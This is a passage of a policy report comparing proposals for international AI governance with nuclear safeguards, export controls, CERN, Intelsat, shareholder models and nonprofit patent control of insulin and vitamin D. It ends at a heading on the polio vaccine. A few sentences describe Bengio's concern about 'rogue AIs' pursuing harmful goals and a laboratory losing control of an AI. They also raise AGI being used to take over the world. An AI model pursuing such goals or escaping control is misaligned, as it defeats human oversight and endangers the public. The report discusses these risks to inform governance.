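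The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. In return, those members got a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

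The IAEA has less access in countries that have nuclear weapons than in countries that don't. In a country without them, safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. The five weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty each offer a list of sites, and the agency picks some of them to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items, as NEI Magazine notes in its account of the 2024 results.

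An AI agency with the IAEA's rules would inspect most of the world but largely exempt the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models. The arms control treaties of the late Cold War, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, are a closer precedent for inspections meant to prevent a race between the United States and China.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

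### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country with comprehensive safeguards begins by declaring its nuclear material and describing the design of each plant. Inspectors then visit to check that each plant matches its description. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. These procedures do not cover mines, which the 1946 plan would have controlled first.

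Inspectors then compare the plant's books with their own measurements:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 45 kg. It should have 95 kg left. If inspectors measure 94 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors get these figures by counting and weighing items, using radiation detectors, and sending small samples to IAEA laboratories for more accurate analysis.

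No measurement is exact, so a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid will nearly always have some material unaccounted for. If a plant processed 800 kg a year and measured it to within one per cent, 8 kg could disappear without exceeding the margin of error.

A country could also cheat between visits. It might replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record activity in places such as spent fuel stores. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

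### Significant quantities and warning time

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The detection goals in the last column come from older IAEA training slides.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
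|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

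The inspectors want to find a diversion while other governments still have time to respond. The figures don't guarantee this for metal, because a country could finish the parts before the month is over. But the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time to assemble the bomb.

The thresholds also reflect the agency's limited budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who might be building a bomb. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded, so any change would start a political argument over who should pay.

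### What inspectors missed in Iraq and could not stop in North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work in other parts of Tuwaitha. Checks on the declared material had not revealed the programme because Iraq had left it out of its declarations.

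The IAEA had concentrated on checking that countries' declarations were correct, and now it also had to check that they were complete. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen safeguards, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. The IAEA cannot make countries accept the protocol, but those that do must report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places.

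In North Korea, the inspectors did find evidence of cheating. In 1992, their samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have shown whether this was true. It left the NPT in 2003, after a decade of threats and partial agreements, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors later returned, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. Other governments now have to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and earthquake sensors, according to Georgia Tech.

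Iran shows that inspectors can also lose track of material they have already measured. Before the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. A year later, Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reported that inspectors still had no access to key sites and that nobody outside Iran could confirm what had happened to the stockpile. The IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that some of the declared material had gone to other uses. An interim peace accord in June 2026 provided for inspectors to return, but Iran said important sites would stay closed until it had a final deal (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

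An AI agency could fail in the same ways. Wider access would help it find an undeclared data centre, as it helped the IAEA after Iraq. But that access would do little if a government expelled the inspectors, because only other governments could punish that. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

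In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in a statement for OpenAI that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Such an authority would have more power than the IAEA, since national regulators decide whether a reactor can run.

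UN Secretary-General António Guterres also suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for AI (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis cited the agency as an example to follow when an interviewer asked about Oppenheimer (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

By late 2026 company heads were arguing mainly about how fast to develop AI. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Amodei's detailed proposals were for American legislation. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in March the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.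 Since the White House opposed even a national regulator, it is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

The strongest calls for an international body came from the UN. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed him, wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons and said the United States and China had to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

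Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is less enthusiastic. He told RIA Novosti in July that the world of algorithms is too complex for anyone to put what happens in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and claim to govern it. He preferred to agree on some common criteria and get minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because it is hard to control how the technology spreads.

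### Fissile material and chips compared

Under most plans for an AI inspectorate, it would track advanced chips, as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. The comparison is better in some respects than in others.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | The few countries with plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Nvidia dominates design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML |
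| How easily outsiders can detect it | It is radioactive, and large nuclear plants are hard to hide | Smugglers can move chips easily, but large data centres are hard to hide |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes. Reactors burn fuel, and a bomb destroys its material | No. A chip can train one model after another |
| How fast the required amount falls | Slowly. The IAEA's uranium thresholds date from 1980 | Quickly, as chips and training methods improve |
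| Whether anyone can copy the product | No. A second bomb needs as much material again | Yes. Anyone with the weights can copy the model |

Chips compare well with uranium on the first point, because fewer companies can make the best chips than countries can enrich uranium. Horowitz and Kahn expect this to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

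The third difference causes the most trouble for inspectors. Accounting works for plutonium because plutonium that a country diverts is missing from its recorded location. A forbidden training run leaves every chip in its rack, so inspectors could count all the chips in a data centre and still not know what the owner had trained on them. They would need a record of how the chips were used. Researchers have suggested chips that keep tamper-resistant logs, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declarations.

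Inspectors have to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, because the finished model can be copied and they have no warning time left. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so they might notice the run in time.

### Why a threshold for chips ages faster

Ferguson mentions a rule of thumb that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 12 to 16 months. Suppose that countries agree to declare any data centre with at least $1 billion worth of chips, because training a dangerous model in a reasonable time takes that many. If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the chips for the same training run cost:

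*$1 billion × 2^(−t/d)*

| Years after the agreement | Cost if power per dollar doubles every 16 months | Cost if it doubles every 12 months | IAEA threshold for plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 8 kg |
| 2 | $354 million | $250 million | 8 kg |
| 5 | $74 million | $31 million | 8 kg |
| 10 | $5.5 million | $1 million | 8 kg |

After five years, a developer could train the same dangerous model in a data centre no more than one-thirteenth of the size that must be declared. If better training methods also halved the computing needed each year, the chips would cost between about $1 million and $2.3 million by then.

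The plutonium column stays the same because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs. Skilled designers can manage with less than beginners, which is one reason to think 8 kg is too high. But the IAEA's and the Department of Energy's figures differ only by a factor of two, and chips improve that much in 12 to 16 months by Ferguson's rule of thumb.

An agreement could set its limit in arithmetic operations instead of money, as Anthropic's proposed law does. Cheaper chips would not help anyone stay under such a limit, but each year more developers could afford to exceed it, so inspectors would have more developers to check. Models trained below the limit would also become more capable as methods improved. Either kind of limit would need frequent revision, and the IAEA's experience suggests that governments will resist any revision that requires more inspections.

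### Whether verification could be manageable

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, included in Hatz's review, makes the most careful case for optimism. Baker examined how verification worked under three types of nuclear agreement and considered AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than the ones governments have managed with nuclear weapons.

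Baker recommends two main preparations. Engineers would develop secure, affordable ways for inspectors to check what chips have done without learning a company's secrets. Governments would start an inspection system before it was complete, so that they could quickly close its gaps once they had the political will.

The IAEA's history supports the second recommendation. When inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, the agency already had trained staff, legal agreements and decades of practice. It still took six years to produce the Additional Protocol, which would be a very long delay in AI. Nuclear history gives less support to the first recommendation, because the IAEA mainly measures material, while an AI agency would have to verify computations.

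Horowitz and Kahn think the whole approach is mistaken. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. In their view AI has no such input, since chips will spread and better algorithms can partly replace them. They also argue that a country gains enormously from even one crude nuclear weapon, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with its quality. They would rather strengthen existing standards bodies and regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

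Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a finite input that governments can restrict, and note that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Their main objection to the nuclear analogy is that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use and AI does not. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is. France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations, which separates plutonium that could also be used in weapons, and the IAEA exists largely because the line is unclear. But they are right that no physical feature separates a model that helps design medicines from one that helps design poisons. They suggest agreements about behaviour instead. The United States and China could, for example, notify each other before large training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to give notice of dangerous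 manoeuvres at sea.

The critics make a strong case against using chip controls to stop AI from spreading, because dangerous abilities will become cheaper to reproduce. Their case is weaker against Baker's narrower idea of verifying limits on very large projects. A country that wanted to pull far ahead of its rivals would probably need far more chips than anyone else, even if chips became cheap, so inspectors would have only a few huge data centres to watch. Such an agreement could slow a race for some years even if it didn't keep older models away from criminals. Notice of large training runs would also be more useful if inspectors could check it.

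### "Chips for Peace" and the American rules on remote access

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" borrows its name and structure from Eisenhower's programme. As Hatz summarises it, participating countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting non-participating countries' access to essential inputs such as chips.

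This is closer to the NPT's bargain than export controls alone, because countries would get something for accepting limits. It could also reproduce the treaty's inequality. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, warn that a club of technologically advanced countries could widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. Countries outside the club would want to know who decides how much of the benefit to share, and whether members could later change their minds.

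The United States has gone furthest with the third commitment. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, so they could use the chips without importing them.

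People can use AI chips in another country over the internet, a problem nuclear inspectors have never had with plutonium. A control that covers only where chips are shipped therefore misses an important means of access. Controlling remote use requires identifying a data centre's actual customers, and a company could hide its identity by using an intermediary in a third country.

The rule could still have a large effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. This is some evidence against the view that chips are too easy to replace to be worth controlling, although a company hoping to avoid restrictions might exaggerate their harm.

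Nuclear suppliers also restrict exports, but they tie the restrictions to inspection. Since the 1970s they have kept a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that they export only if the IAEA can apply safeguards to the nuclear material involved, so a buyer can get a reactor by accepting inspectors. The American government could offer licences to data centres that let an international body verify how they use their chips, which would give the owners a commercial reason to accept inspection.

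## Jointly owned laboratories and companies: CERN and Intelsat

Countries never set up the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946, but they have owned other costly technologies together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has belonged to a group of states since 1954. Intelsat, a consortium that governments formed in 1964, built and owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Both appeal to people who want an international AI project without the secrecy and military purpose of the Manhattan Project.

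### How CERN's members share control

The twelve states at the 1953 conference that approved CERN's founding convention included Britain, France, West Germany, neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia, according to the record on Overheid.nl. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to fundamental research and closely related work, bars it from military work, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

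Each CERN member has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Since 1957 members have contributed in proportion to their average national income over three years, although the council can cap the largest shares. A budget needs a two-thirds majority. If all twelve original members voted, the eight with the smallest economies could pass a budget against the wishes of the other four, which provided most of the money.

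A CERN member that loses a vote has some protection. It chooses which research programmes to join and pays only for those. It can also leave, which the convention barred only during its first seven years in force. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, but governments may withhold any information they consider sensitive for their security. That exception hardly affects particle physics, but a government could apply it to almost all the important information about frontier AI.

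### What "CERN for AI" has come to mean

People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three things: shared resources for scientists, a European laboratory that competes with American and Chinese companies, and a single international project to build AGI. Only the first two have funding.

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024 while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. According to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission means to keep that promise through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE links existing centres across the continent and has no central laboratory. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) calls it a "virtual institute" and gives its pilot €107 million. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial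 intelligence in science* also links it to €600 million from the EU's research programme.

The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and several other companies and foundations promised in October 2026 to support RAISE in kind, which can include providing computing time and access to advanced models. CERN's members pay for their own accelerators, whereas RAISE will rely partly on gifts from companies that already have the equipment.

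The EU has had trouble paying for its own equipment. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the plan at €30 billion but found that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American.

The second meaning became more concrete on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. It will be a nonprofit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on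 AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027.

Like CERN, EFAI is a single laboratory backed by several states. But its purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, which gives its members a reason to keep valuable results to themselves. Its initial funding is also small, only a few per cent of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was seeking from investors at about the same time.

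### Bengio's network of nonprofit laboratories

Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed spreading the work over many laboratories. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning, wants a group of democracies to prepare for "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. Independent nonprofit laboratories would develop safe AI systems to defend against rogue ones. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers.

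Bengio opposes a single laboratory because it could fail in a way nobody else could correct. If one laboratory in a network lost control of an AI, the others could use systems at least as capable against it. If one of the democracies collapsed, the rest would still balance its power. He wants nonprofits because investors would push a company to keep its discoveries to itself and to sell autonomous AI, even if less autonomous AI were safer. He wants the laboratories to be independent of governments because a government might use their work against its rivals or domestic opponents. The members would agree to forbid using the research for military or economic dominance.

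The network would keep CERN's joint funding and independent staff but not its openness. Bengio thinks that publishing the defences would help attackers get round them, so the laboratories would share most results only with one another. That sharing creates a different way for all the laboratories to fail at once, since a spy who got into the least secure one could take the work of all of them. CERN has not faced this problem because it publishes its results.

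CERN shows that governments will pay for research they have promised not to use for weapons. They could easily make that promise about particle physics, but it would be much harder to keep with an AI that was good at finding weaknesses in other countries' computers. The laboratories would also need AI as capable as the systems they were defending against, and that would now cost far more than governments have offered for any joint laboratory.

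### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Intelsat was a business whose members expected a return on their money. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) traces its founding to the American government's wish for a quick success in the space race. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. Officials expected AT&T to serve mainly the profitable routes to Europe, but they wanted a system that would also reach poorer countries and keep them from turning to the Soviet Union.

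Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private company with a public task. Half the shares went to telephone and telegraph carriers and half to the general public, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat, and Comsat managed the satellites for it.

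Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the satellite time they used. In return they got service, a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, as well as international ones. This put the American share at about 60 per cent.

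Under a simple majority rule, the United States could have decided everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision therefore needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute about budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the Americans could go ahead with those three countries and without European support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

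The United States had agreed from the start to renegotiate these terms, and the new ones took effect in 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | About 60 per cent at first, and never below 50.5 per cent | At most 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
| Who managed the satellites | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Members could not set them up | Members could set them up through an agreed procedure |

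Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Domestic satellites, regional systems and eventually fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Because its rules barred it from charging different prices in different countries, competition in rich countries also forced it to cut prices everywhere. The end of the Cold War removed much of the American government's reason for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

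### The case for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar regard Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance together. They stress that the United States had the money and skill to build the system alone, but chose partners because imposing a system on others would have won less goodwill. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

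Intelsat also took only two years to set up. The Americans kept the talks outside the United Nations, negotiated with a few allies and postponed the hardest questions to a later agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest the same approach for AI, in which a small group of founders has full access to the technology and a larger group joins later with less. They add that the founders could influence the kinds of AI that companies develop, as the American government did when it pushed for satellites in fixed positions above the Earth instead of AT&T's moving ones.

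They argue that Intelsat is a promising model if there is going to be an international AGI project, but they don't claim that such a project is a good idea. MacAskill was more specific in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which he described as work in progress. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. In his proposal, a few democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

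### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The model would not involve a new international organisation, and Bostrom calls it close to the present situation. The main changes would be wider shareholding, stronger company boards, and promises by the host government not to seize the companies. A single country might own up to 20 per cent of a company.

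Bostrom thinks this has several advantages over a Manhattan Project for AI. Taxpayers wouldn't have to fund it, and the companies and their investors would be less likely to resist. Either the company or the government could block a dangerous model, whereas in a state project only the government could. Foreign governments would have less reason to race or sabotage the project if they owned part of the winner.

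Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is between 0.90 and 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

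This comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests that a company could issue several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders owned 1 per cent of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else owned shares with one vote each, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree to that.

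He objects that an AGI project on CERN's model would need a great deal of public money, would probably move more slowly than a company, and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. He thinks open investment would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI, and that its private shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. He concedes that other countries might see an intergovernmental project as more legitimate. They might also get more of the profits, because the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company.

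Bostrom's most original argument is that foreigners can rely on American property law more than on American treaties. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share atomic research during and after the war. Congress ended this sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. American courts will follow a later act of Congress even if it breaks a treaty, but the constitutional right to compensation for seized property also covers foreigners.

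Compensation would protect the shareholders' money but not their influence. If the United States bought out every foreign investor at a fair price, it would meet its constitutional duty and still have sole control of the AI. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has also frozen foreign assets during security crises. To make a takeover harder, he suggests putting some data centres abroad, or designing them to run only while enough countries keep sending a coded approval. The American government would have to accept these limits, yet in 2026 it was considering stakes in AI companies and restricting Chinese companies' access even to rented chips.

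### What readers of the proposal objected to

Readers discussed Bostrom's paper at length on the online forum LessWrong. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger from AI, and objected that the paper's model would make people who had been less careful rich. Bostrom replied that governments should not punish people afterwards for investing under the existing rules, but could tax the largest gains more heavily. Such a tax would take part of the early investors' gains but leave them with whatever votes they have.

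Others thought he had merely described the present situation and called it a model. One asked what would stop a company from using AGI to take over the world. Bostrom pointed again to the two vetoes, and said that officials in a government laboratory might try to seize power too. That is true, but a company that uses its veto in a competitive market may lose business to one that doesn't. Bostrom recognises this problem and treats it as a reason to have one AGI company, or very few, but having fewer companies would give the head of each one more power.

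Readers also objected that company managers often serve themselves, and that the profit motive has led whole industries, such as tobacco, to act against the public. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions. Readers doubted that the model would work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection, and he agreed that this made it less likely to work there. The complaint that ordinary people could hardly buy shares in the leading AI companies has become weaker since Anthropic drew up a share prospectus.

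Bostrom disagreed most sharply with a reader who wanted no AGI until someone could show it was safe. He said the paper compares ways of developing AGI and doesn't address whether to develop it. A shareholder model is a poor choice for anyone who may want to stop developing AGI, because it gives influential people around the world a financial reason to continue.

### Which of their conditions hold for AI

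CERN's members could promise to publish everything because nobody could make much money, or a weapon, from the results. This is clearly not true of frontier AI, but it is true of some AI research, including much of the work on using AI in science and on testing models for dangerous behaviour. A company gains little by hiding a good safety test, and everyone benefits if others use it. A joint laboratory for this work could follow CERN's rules quite closely. It would not restrain anyone building more powerful models, just as CERN left its members free to run their own physics laboratories.

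Intelsat is a closer match because its product was valuable, but it depended on other conditions.

| Condition that helped Intelsat | Whether it holds for frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One country was well ahead of everyone else | Partly. American companies lead, but Chinese ones are probably only months behind |
| That country needed partners to use the technology | Mostly not. Satellite calls needed ground stations and radio frequencies abroad, while AI reaches foreign customers over the internet |
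| Its government controlled an essential input | No. The American government controlled the rockets, but private companies own most of the data centres |
| Armed forces could use separate systems | Partly. They can add secret data and tools, but may want the same underlying models |

The United States does need partners to make AI chips, since it relies on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives its allies a stronger position than they had in 1964. But both companies already sell to the American industry without getting votes in return. Their governments could demand a say in AGI only by threatening to stop these sales, and stopping them would hurt one of each country's most valuable companies.

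China is a bigger problem. The Americans could leave the Soviet Union out of Intelsat because it was behind in satellite communication and made most of its long-distance calls within its own borders. An AGI consortium without China would be in a race with its strongest competitor and would not have the monopoly that MacAskill wants. To ban frontier training elsewhere, its members would have to persuade or force China to accept inspection.

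The American government also accepted a smaller share after 1973 because it had always expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it cared most about the early decisions. If AI systems speed up AI research, an American lead might grow instead. Allies would then have little reason to trust a promise of more votes later, and would do better to ask that some of the data centres and model weights be on their territory from the start.

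## Nonprofit control in medicine, biology and industry

CERN and Intelsat belonged to governments. Universities, charities and foundations have also controlled valuable technologies, sometimes for decades, and their record is more direct evidence about nonprofit control than nuclear history is. Writers on AI have compared OpenAI's nonprofit parent with the foundations behind Hershey and Novo Nordisk. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also held a conference on AI at Asilomar, the Californian site where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The comparisons with insulin, vitamin D, the polio vaccine and the human genome are this report's own.

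### Insulin and the University of Toronto

In January 1922 a young diabetic close to death recovered after doctors in Toronto injected him with an extract of cattle pancreas. Medical ethics at the time forbade doctors to profit from patents on treatments. But the discoverers of insulin feared that someone else would patent it and restrict the supply, or sell dangerous batches. *The insulin market reaches 100* (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022) reports that Charles Best and James Collip transferred the Canadian patent to the University of Toronto for one dollar each. Frederick Banting at first didn't want his name on any patent, but he signed the American application because leaving out a main inventor could have made the patent invalid.

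The university could not mass-produce insulin, so in May 1922 it gave the American drug company Eli Lilly exclusive rights in the United States for one year. Lilly's research director had asked for a longer term before the agreement began, as a telegram in University of Toronto Libraries' *The Manufacture of Insulin* shows. Cassier and Sinding (2008), in *Patenting in the public interest*, found a flaw in the agreement, which required Lilly to share its improvements and hand over its patents on them, except the American ones. Within months, Lilly's George Walden had raised the insulin yield 10 to 100 times. Lilly then applied for an American patent on both the product and the method, without telling the university. Toronto's patent adviser warned that the patent would give Lilly a complete monopoly in the United States.

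Toronto responded by supporting a rival application from a St Louis researcher who had come up with a similar idea. Lilly eventually gave its patent to the university. Cassier and Sinding think the company probably did not want to lose the university's scientific help, or to fight the discoverers of a life-saving drug in court. Lilly also suggested that all future licensees put their patents into a pool controlled by the university, which would stop a competitor from shutting Lilly out of the market.

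From 1923 the university licensed several companies on strict terms. It approved their scientists, inspected their plants, tested their batches in its own laboratory and vetted their advertising. If it disagreed with a company about the price, three auditors set it, and the company had to accept their price or give up the licence. The university knew what insulin cost to make because its Connaught Laboratories made it. In the 1930s Lilly was selling insulin for 3.5 per cent of the original price, although better production methods must explain much of that fall.

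Toronto charged a royalty of 5 per cent and spent the money on research and testing. Britain's Medical Research Council, which held the British patents, objected to the royalty because it thought patients should not have to pay for research in this way. The council offered Toronto a British patent only on condition that nobody paid royalties on it.

Events in Denmark suggest the patents mattered. Insulin could not be patented there, and the British scientist Henry Dale complained that a profit-seeking company was hindering the local insulin committee, which could not control production.

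Toronto's control over insulin weakened when its basic patents expired. A 1941 law required the Food and Drug Administration to test every batch sold in the United States, and the next year Lilly stopped sending samples to Toronto. The university also had no control over the genetically engineered insulins that came much later. By the start of this century, three companies had over 96 per cent of the world market. Beran and colleagues report that the American price of a vial of one modified insulin rose from $21 in 1999 to $322 in 2019.

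### Vitamin D and the margarine makers

Harry Steenbock of the University of Wisconsin found that ultraviolet light creates vitamin D in many foods. Vitamin D prevents rickets, a bone disease that was most common among the poor. Steenbock assigned the patents to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), a nonprofit that licensed companies to use the process and spent part of the income on research at the university. By the end of 1939 the licences had brought in about $7.5 million, and about a tenth of that went to Steenbock.

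WARF refused to let anyone use the process on margarine. Wisconsin had a powerful dairy industry, and the state restricted margarine to protect butter. In *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (1945), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called margarine "the butter of the poor" and suggested that withholding the process from the people who most needed it might be against the public interest. The court left that question to the Attorney General and ruled against WARF on the narrower ground that its patents were invalid.

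The Justice Department was already pursuing WARF, which it charged with conspiring with 16 companies to suppress competition, according to Time's *Storm Over Sunshine D*. WARF's *Agreeing to Disagree* dismisses much of this as grandstanding, because people could also get vitamin D from sunlight, oily fish or synthetic products. That is a fair reply to the monopoly charge, but it does not explain why WARF's licences singled out margarine. In a 1946 settlement, WARF admitted no wrongdoing and dedicated the patents to the public.

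Toronto and WARF had similar legal powers and aims, and both said their control protected patients. But WARF was much closer to a local industry with interests to protect. A nonprofit that controlled an AI company could also come to favour the donors, suppliers or region it depended on, even without shareholders.

### The charity that paid for the polio vaccine

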